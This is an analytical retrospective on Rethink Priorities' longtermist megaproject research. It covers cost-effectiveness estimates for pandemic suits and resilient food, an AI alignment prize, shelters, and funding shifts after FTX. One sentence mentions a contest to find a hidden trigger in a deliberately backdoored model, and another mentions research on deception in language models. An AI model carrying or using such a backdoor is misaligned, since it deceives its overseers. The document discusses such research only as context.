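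Buhl suspected that ALLFED's survey respondents had considered every effect of a nuclear war, while she had considered only food shortages. If so, part of the gap exists because they answered different questions, and the respondents' broader question is the wrong one for evaluating seaweed farms, which don't prevent the other effects. One commenter suggested that the gap might also reflect some people's worry that a world damaged by nuclear war would later develop advanced AI that locked in worse values.

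Another commenter estimated that protecting a single country's food supply would do harm on average in 59 of the 145 countries analysed, because better-fed countries keep more economic power and some might use it badly. The commenter was very uncertain about this assumption, and estimated that protecting the whole world's food supply would be beneficial. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) has since reviewed the options for disasters that block sunlight, destroy infrastructure or do both. The review helps answer what people could eat, but Buhl and ALLFED mainly disagreed about whether civilisation would recover.

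### What the averages conceal

The reported costs are higher than those calculated from the inputs. The following table shows the results of multiplying the midpoints of Buhl's ranges, using her own total for the risk from nuclear war.

| | Protective suit | Emergency food |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30 million | $55 million |
| Existential risk this century | 1.5% | 0.18% |
| Share removed if the project succeeds | 2.75% | 17.5% |
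| Chance of success | 50% | 37.5% |
| Expected reduction, in basis points | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Cost per basis point from midpoints | $15 million | $47 million |
| Cost per basis point as reported | $27 million | $260 million |

For food, the reported figure is more than five times the one calculated from the midpoints of the input ranges. Geometric midpoints give $48 million, which hardly narrows the gap. The gap probably arises because Buhl's software, Guesstimate, draws thousands of random values for each input and normally displays the average result. Buhl refreshed the food model 11 times, left out refreshes that gave a negative cost, and took the median of the values displayed. Her "median" is therefore probably the median of 11 averages.

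An average cost per basis point can be much higher than the cost divided by the average benefit. Suppose a $50 million project is equally likely to reduce risk by 1.9 basis points or by 0.1. Its average benefit is 1 basis point, which gives $50 million per basis point. But the two possible costs per basis point are $26 million and $500 million, which average $263 million. The gap between the two figures grows as the lowest possible benefit gets closer to zero. The negative results also show that some of the random inputs fell below zero, which makes no sense for a probability.

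A funder who wants the largest average reduction in risk should divide the cost by the expected benefit. On that measure, the food project meets even the $100 million bar. The suit is about three times as cost-effective, compared with about ten times based on the reported figures. Buhl cited the tenfold difference as one reason for ranking food lower.

Peter Wildeford found related problems in the Rethink Priorities model of protective equipment, and Buhl agreed with his corrections. The model allowed for failure by halving the benefit, when it should have set the benefit to zero in half of the outcomes. It also used 1.5% as the typical pandemic risk because that is halfway between 0.0002% and 3%. The geometric mean is about 0.024%, roughly 60 times lower.

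In Wildeford's corrected model, the suit reduces risk by 1.5 basis points on average, although the 70% interval is only 0 to 0.2. Dividing Buhl's $30 million by 1.5 gives $20 million per basis point, close to her original figure and to the $12 million that another commenter, Stan Pinsent, calculated. Wildeford also averaged the cost per basis point over the cases where the suit works, and got $10.3 billion. The project looks cheap because of a small chance that pandemic risk is near the top of the range, but it achieves very little in most of the model's outcomes.

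### Prizes for AI alignment

O'Brien's investigation for Rethink Priorities considers a heavily advertised contest that would award tens of millions of dollars or more for solving important problems in alignment. The main aim would be to get more people to spend time on these problems, especially able mathematicians and computer scientists from outside the field. O'Brien estimated that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety since 2000. He calculated the cost of an hour of research rather than a cost per basis point.

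O'Brien compared an alignment prize with the Millennium Prizes, which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered since 2000 for solving seven famous problems. The prize platform Superlinear had estimated, without giving a source, that people had spent 1 million hours on one of them, P versus NP. O'Brien multiplied this by seven and guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract a fortieth of the resulting 7 million hours. He gave it a 5% chance of attracting a quarter.

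| Success compared with the Millennium Prizes | Hours of research | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 175,000 | about $5,700 | about $570 |
| 1/4 | 1,750,000 | about $570 | about $57 |

At $570 an hour, a full working year costs over $1.1 million. Only the last figure in the table, about $114,000 a year, is close to an ordinary salary. O'Brien acknowledged that offering alignment researchers very large salaries might be better. He doubted that a $1 billion prize would attract many more entries than a $100 million one. He had used the larger figure because funders were discussing it at the time.

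These prices also assume that somebody wins. If nobody does, the sponsor keeps most of the money, though O'Brien worried that an unclaimed prize would damage the reputation of a young field. The number of hours spent on a problem hardly matters if somebody solves it and the solution is really worth $1 billion.

Oliver Zhang, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, objected that the Millennium Prizes benefit from the prestige of their problems among mathematicians. O'Brien's own method supports this, since it implies that the seven $1 million prizes bought 7 million hours of work at a dollar an hour. Hardly anyone would do that work for the money, and a sponsor can't buy the same prestige with a larger prize. O'Brien accepted that the objection made the project look somewhat worse. In hindsight, he would have started from existing alignment and machine learning contests, as Zhang suggested.

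O'Brien was "mildly excited" about a prize, but only if somebody ran it especially well. The main obstacle was finding a question that mattered for alignment, that outsiders could work on, and whose answer judges could check. Alignment researchers disagreed about which questions mattered most. A badly chosen question could waste people's time or encourage them to make AI more capable without making it safer. He suggested bringing researchers together to propose questions, then surveying potential entrants.

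Supporters of prizes have since looked for problems whose answers are easier to check. One candidate is a device that would let outsiders confirm that a data centre is running AI models and not training new ones, because a sponsor can specify in advance what the device must do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the trading firm Jane Street ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. A prize for solving alignment as a whole still faces O'Brien's difficulty, since someone would have to decide whether an entry had solved it.

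### What fifteen hours of research can show

Buhl's investigations show that a newcomer to a subject can do some useful work in two days. She traced how each project might reduce risk, found out who was already working on it, and learned from Patel that the suit's success might depend on something her model left out. She and O'Brien also showed their inputs, so readers could find mistakes.

The same two days were too short to settle the most important numbers, such as the risk from engineered pandemics or the chance of recovering from a nuclear war. Experts disagree about these by factors of ten or more, so the researchers had to borrow a figure or guess. They also had little time to reconsider how they had framed the problem. Buhl realised only late that more durable equipment, which would work without electricity, might also be worth developing. Linch Zhang caught a crucial error in her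 cost-effectiveness estimate.

Buhl advised the team against starting a food project because other groups were better placed, which was much the same reason she gave for protective equipment. ALLFED already planned more pilots if it could raise the money, and a team at Penn State University had about $3 million from Open Philanthropy, so an entrepreneur might do better to join an existing group. On protective equipment, the team would have had to train or hire people before it could add much. Buhl thought ten more hours on that subject would probably not change her mind, but forty might.

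She had found eleven individuals, groups and funders involved in protective equipment, and others that preferred not to be listed. Her list didn't show how much work each was doing, though it made the field look fairly busy. Three years later, after three weeks of research and more than fifty interviews, BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working full-time on protective equipment for pandemics.

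## What came of the work, and how was it received?

The General Longtermism team did about 54.5 full-time months of research in its first eleven months. It spent $721,000, of which $542,000 went on direct costs, mostly pay, and the rest on overheads. In the annual account for Rethink Priorities, Zhang listed "outputs and outcomes" and avoided the word "impact", because almost any real benefit would come after 2022 and take a lot more work. The team's work that year led to several small organisations but no megaproject.

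### The small organisations

The Special Projects team, which handles operations for outside projects, has grown the most, though Zhang left its design to colleagues. According to Rethink Priorities, the team's early projects included Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) expected the seven projects it was supporting to spend $6.45 million that year. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) forecast $7.7 million for eight projects in 2025.

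Those sums are the projects' own budgets, and some of the projects would have existed anyway. Truthful AI, for example, which studies deception in language models, moved over from another sponsor. But the head of Consultants for Impact, a careers group, said in an advertisement for the service that nearly 90% of the group's impact over the past year depended on the support.

Renan Araujo's main project was Condor Camp, which introduces talented Brazilian students to longtermist causes. Its pilot took 13 students to Cusco, Peru, from 29 July to 3 August 2022. Some later founded what Zhang described as Brazil's first EA university group and its first university group on AI safety. The camp was seeking funding at the end of that year. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197, and Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2024) records another of $652,465. Together, the grants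 exceed what the whole General Longtermism team spent in its first eleven months. A third camp took place in Mexico City, with 17 places for Brazilians, according to FGV's *Condor Camp*.

Ben Snodin spent most of April to September 2022 on Pathfinder, a careers service for experienced professionals that he founded with Claire Boine. It had worked with 110 people by the end of the year. Snodin stepped back for personal reasons, but the service continued under the name Successif, according to its *helping mid-career and senior professionals have impactful careers*. By mid-2025 its advisers had led over 400 sessions with more than 200 people, according to its *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation*. In 2026 it offered a free 17-week course, the *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*.

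Jam Kraprayoon's work on air sterilisation stayed closer to research. He looked at whether ultraviolet light could disinfect indoor air on a large scale and found the case reasonably convincing. With the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner, he released a report for funders and sent comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency. He also helped survey Americans' attitudes to the technology.

Other work stopped because there was nobody to continue it. Max Räuker came up with two ideas for recruiting AI safety researchers that seemed ready to try, but he then moved to AI governance and nobody took them up.

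### Shelters

Zhang had been keen on shelters for several years, hoping that a well-supplied refuge would let some people survive a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, and then rebuild. In 2022 Zhang wrote private planning documents and looked for someone to lead a shelters project.

Zhang also recommended two grants. One went to an anonymous engineer who wanted to find out whether the work suited him. The other went to Tereza Flidrova, an architect in training. *EA Architect* describes the survey she was already doing of shelters, from government refuges to private bunkers. Her grant led to SHELTER Weekend, a meeting in Oxford in August 2022. In *Apply to join SHELTER Weekend this August*, the organisers wrote that they hoped participants might join a shelter-building organisation if one came out of the event.

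One participant, the Finnish researcher Janne Korhonen, came away doubting that anyone should build a shelter. Korhonen argued in *Sheltering humanity against x-risk* that a shelter able to save even a small group from an otherwise fatal catastrophe is probably infeasible, for social and political reasons as well as technical ones. Korhonen also argued that a refuge for the rich could raise the risk, because powerful people who expect to escape a disaster have less reason to prevent it, and that in many scenarios a few survivors could not restore an industrial civilisation.

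According to Korhonen, two cheaper strategies, neither of which needs a bunker, seemed to attract the most support at the weekend meeting. One was to protect existing facilities that the world would need in a disaster, such as vaccine factories. The other was to help relatively isolated communities withstand disease, if they wanted the help. This summary is one person's impression of the meeting.

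Zhang concluded at the end of 2022 that work on shelters had made noticeably less progress than hoped. Zhang hadn't found anyone who was an excellent fit to lead the full project, and didn't know whether the movement lacked people with the right skills, the search had needed more time, or the job was easier than it looked.

By then Zhang thought this was partly fortunate, because building shelters no longer met the bar for longtermist funding. Zhang now expected advanced AI relatively soon, which presumably leaves a shelter less time to be useful, and Korhonen doubted that shelters could protect anyone from a hostile AI. The movement also had about a quarter of the money Zhang had assumed. If the team's bar of $500 million per basis point fell in proportion (a crude assumption), it would be $125 million, and a $200 million refuge would have to reduce existential risk by 1.6 basis points instead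 of 0.4 to be worth building.

Zhang still thought preliminary research was useful, as were some cheaper projects to help civilisation recover. But Zhang admitted to doing a "mediocre-to-poor job" of getting those started and did not expect to do much more. Meanwhile, a separate group had begun recruiting for *Fønix*, a shelter against biological weapons. In May 2023 the group reported that the project had changed considerably, though its goal was largely the same.

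### Farpoint

Zhang had more success with an early-warning centre, a team of forecasters who would watch for turning points such as the start of a pandemic. Zhang proposed it on the forum in March 2022, and a reader called Alex D replied enthusiastically. Alex D had experience in epidemiology, threat intelligence, forecasting and management, and Zhang thought him close to an ideal founder. They met weekly to plan the project, provisionally named Farpoint, which Alex D would run with light advice from Zhang.

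At the end of 2022, Farpoint was still looking for money. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities mentioned an early-stage project called Dendritic, led by Alex Demarsh and Sebastian Lodemann, that would plan for and respond to biological crises. Farpoint probably became Dendritic.

The founder search produced one good match, which began when a founder answered a public post. Zhang had also wanted a general system for matching founders to projects, but reported that "nothing very interesting" had come of it.

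### The FTX collapse and the change of course

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Zhang's rough guess was that the movement's funds had halved twice since January, because of the crash and an earlier fall in technology shares. That would reduce Todd's $46 billion to $11.5 billion, which could still pay for some very large projects. But Zhang saw much less reason to research most megaproject ideas, because nobody would fund them. The exceptions were the few that were most robust or would do the most good.

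The crash also hurt people the team had tried to help. As a regranter for the Future Fund, Zhang had recommended 16 grants from the fund's money to 10 people and groups. After the crash, the moral and legal status of those grants was very uncertain.

FTX's collapse does not seem to have ended the programme by itself. The team had enough money from other sources to last until the end of 2023, and it had begun to move away from megaprojects before the collapse. Zhang said that good small projects were easier to find, that team members preferred them, and that people had criticised the "megaproject" framing on grounds unrelated to funding. Zhang did not say who these critics were or what they objected to.

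Zhang wrote this in December, when an earlier change of course was convenient to claim, but the dates support it. Condor Camp and Pathfinder, both small, were running by the summer. The shift was only partial, because O'Brien was still working out the cost of a $1 billion alignment prize that autumn. Rethink Priorities decided to drop its focus on megaprojects after the crash. In its strategy for the following year, Rethink Priorities (2023) gave the new funding situation as the reason, but also said that most of its best ideas had never been "mega".

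### How readers responded

Readers of the EA Forum liked the team's work but said little about it. Zhang's annual account has a high score of 162 but only nine comments. By comparison, Young's question about projects that could spend $100 million a year drew 173 comments, and Snyder-Beattie and Alley's biosecurity list scored 430. People were keener to discuss megaprojects in general than this team's attempt to find some. The dispute over the word "megaproject" and the doubts about whether charities can grow belong mostly to that wider discussion, much of which took place before the team existed.

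The most useful criticism of the team's work came from readers who corrected the speedruns. When Rethink Priorities asked donors in 2023 for money to hire a research fellow, another reader was surprised that a five-month contract could cost $61,000, since a salary of $75,000 a year would come to about $31,000 over that period. The $61,000 is in line with the team's earlier spending, which averaged about $13,200 per person per month, or $66,000 for five months, including overheads and more senior staff.

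Nobody outside effective altruism seems to have reviewed the work at length. Outsiders also had little to review, because most of the speedruns and the scores behind them were private.

### The Existential Security team

In spring 2023 the team renamed itself the Existential Security team, with Snodin now leading it. Zhang had moved to independent research and, when a reader asked about the change, said that managing had never appealed much and that health and personal matters had left less time for it. The team spent three months considering alternatives, including joining Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, but every member still most wanted to help start new projects.

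The team planned to spend 65% of its time on this, 25% on broad strategic questions and 10% on whatever came up. It wanted five detailed proposals by the end of June and one new project launched by the end of October. It would present the proposals to a group of entrepreneurs, and perhaps employ one or two founders while they developed their own ideas.

In June, about a month after publishing the plan, the team decided to work only on launching AI projects. Most of its best ideas were already about AI, and public attention had made some of them easier to carry out. A narrower focus would also let a small team build expertise and contacts.

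Rethink Priorities published its list of twenty projects the same month. The researchers had started again with about 300 ideas, four-fifths of them from other people. Three researchers scored each idea in about two minutes, asked specialists about the best ones, then spent half an hour on each of the top 30. The work took about 100 hours. They put the chance of dropping any given idea after another five to ten hours of work at 40%, roughly the rate at which ideas had failed in late 2022.

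Eleven of the twenty ideas concern AI alone, including four of the five that the team thought most promising:

- improving information security at the leading AI companies
- helping those companies to agree on safety standards
- preparing more people for careers in AI policy
- helping researchers move from making AI more capable to making it safer

The fifth was to find buyers for biodefence technology. Neither shelters nor emergency food appeared on the public list, although the team had left out some ideas it considered sensitive. The alignment prize was on the list, but its budget had shrunk to hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of dollars.

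Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* also changed the criteria, listing potential impact, cost, downside risk, neglectedness and "pilotability", or how easily someone can try the idea on a small scale. Pilotability suits a time when nobody will pay for a large project at the outset. The list drops two criteria used in 2022, tractability and the team's own comparative advantage, the second presumably because outside founders would run the projects.

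### From 300 ideas to one organisation

Snodin reported at the end of 2023 that the team had seriously considered 19 of its 300 ideas, looked for founders for four, and found a founding team for one. The new organisation was due to start in January 2024 and would prepare university students for careers in US policy on extreme AI risks. The team had also been running an AI advocacy project itself since June.

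Snodin estimated in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* that this took about two and a half years of one person's work. At the team's 2022 rate, that work cost about $400,000, on top of roughly $65,000 to start the new organisation. Snodin thought five similar staff could launch about two projects a year.

He didn't think the results were bad, since the project was only a couple of months late. But the team was giving up incubation as its default approach. Money was harder to get than he had expected, even allowing for the crash, and funders were sceptical of incubators. New organisations were also less valuable when the movement couldn't fund its existing ones.

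Founders were harder to find for AI projects. A project to influence AI companies or governments can do real harm if its leaders misjudge it, so they need to know the subject and the people in it. This ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs from outside the movement, whom the team had hoped to recruit. Some ideas needed only an existing organisation willing to take them on, not a new one. A reader with similar experience agreed that established think tanks could often start such projects more effectively.

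Snodin also came to doubt the weighted factor model. He thought the team would have done better to learn what the leading people in AI safety believed, or to study one area in depth before choosing projects. At least once, the team had found a field far more crowded than its first investigation suggested. He stressed that he held these views with low confidence, and that the team had run only one full founder search.

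### The end of the team

Late in 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) told forum readers that it had a significant funding gap even after counting what it expected from its main donors. Existential security made up about 10% of its spending that year, or roughly $1.1 million, according to the figures in *Rethink Priorities' 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (kierangreig, 2023). In December the team published *Project proposal*, another idea from its incubation work, for a group that would study scenarios for AI safety.

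In March 2024 a reader noticed that the organisation's website no longer listed any existential security staff. The reader asked whether other groups would now do all of its AI work, and whether general donations to Rethink Priorities would reach them. Peter Wildeford replied in May that the former team members were working "under a new banner", which he did not name. AI work continued in the philosophy-minded Worldview Investigations team and in the outside groups that Special Projects supported, where over 50 staff worked on AI. General donations would not go to those groups, so donors who wanted to support them had to say so.

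### New money

Snodin had expected funding for AI projects to improve in one to two years. By 2026, the sums expected were much larger than in 2021. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*), and its employees may give billions more (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Fortune (2026) reported in March that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had promised $1 billion in grants over the following year. The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $180 billion, and it had pledged $25 billion over a longer period (Pathways AI, *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation*).

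Bentham's Bulldog (2026) estimated in *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* that these sources would probably give around $50 billion a year, slightly more than the total Todd thought donors had committed in 2021. That would pay for 500 projects at $100 million each. Much of the money may go to other causes, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the co-founders' pledge as a response to inequality, and the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is partly for the life sciences. The pledges are not legally binding, and, as in 2021, the money depends on the value of a few companies' shares.

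People are making the arguments of 2021 again. Anschell (2026), in *Preparing for a Flush Future*, thought funding was likely to increase greatly and encouraged people to start organisations that could absorb it. A writer at The Counterfactual argued that expanding today's AI safety fellowships and research groups would not be enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, wanted the OpenAI Foundation to spend tens of billions a year. Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 in prizes for short essays on questions including how the foundation should use its money, and complained that nobody seemed to have a concrete plan.

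One reply to the prize question, on a forum page kept by a user called DC, recommended going slowly, with the first two or three years spent on testing ways to give money away and paying critics to find the flaws. The commenter had a chatbot write up the answer. The first year's pilots and audits alone would cost $450 million to $850 million, which is on the scale of a megaproject.

Rethink Priorities also expected many new large donors in 2026. It planned to advise them on where to give, and to set up an AI Strategy team that might incubate projects again. Davis and colleagues wanted $270,000 to pay for two researchers for a year, or $525,000 for four. At the end of September 2025, they had $15,000 set aside for this.
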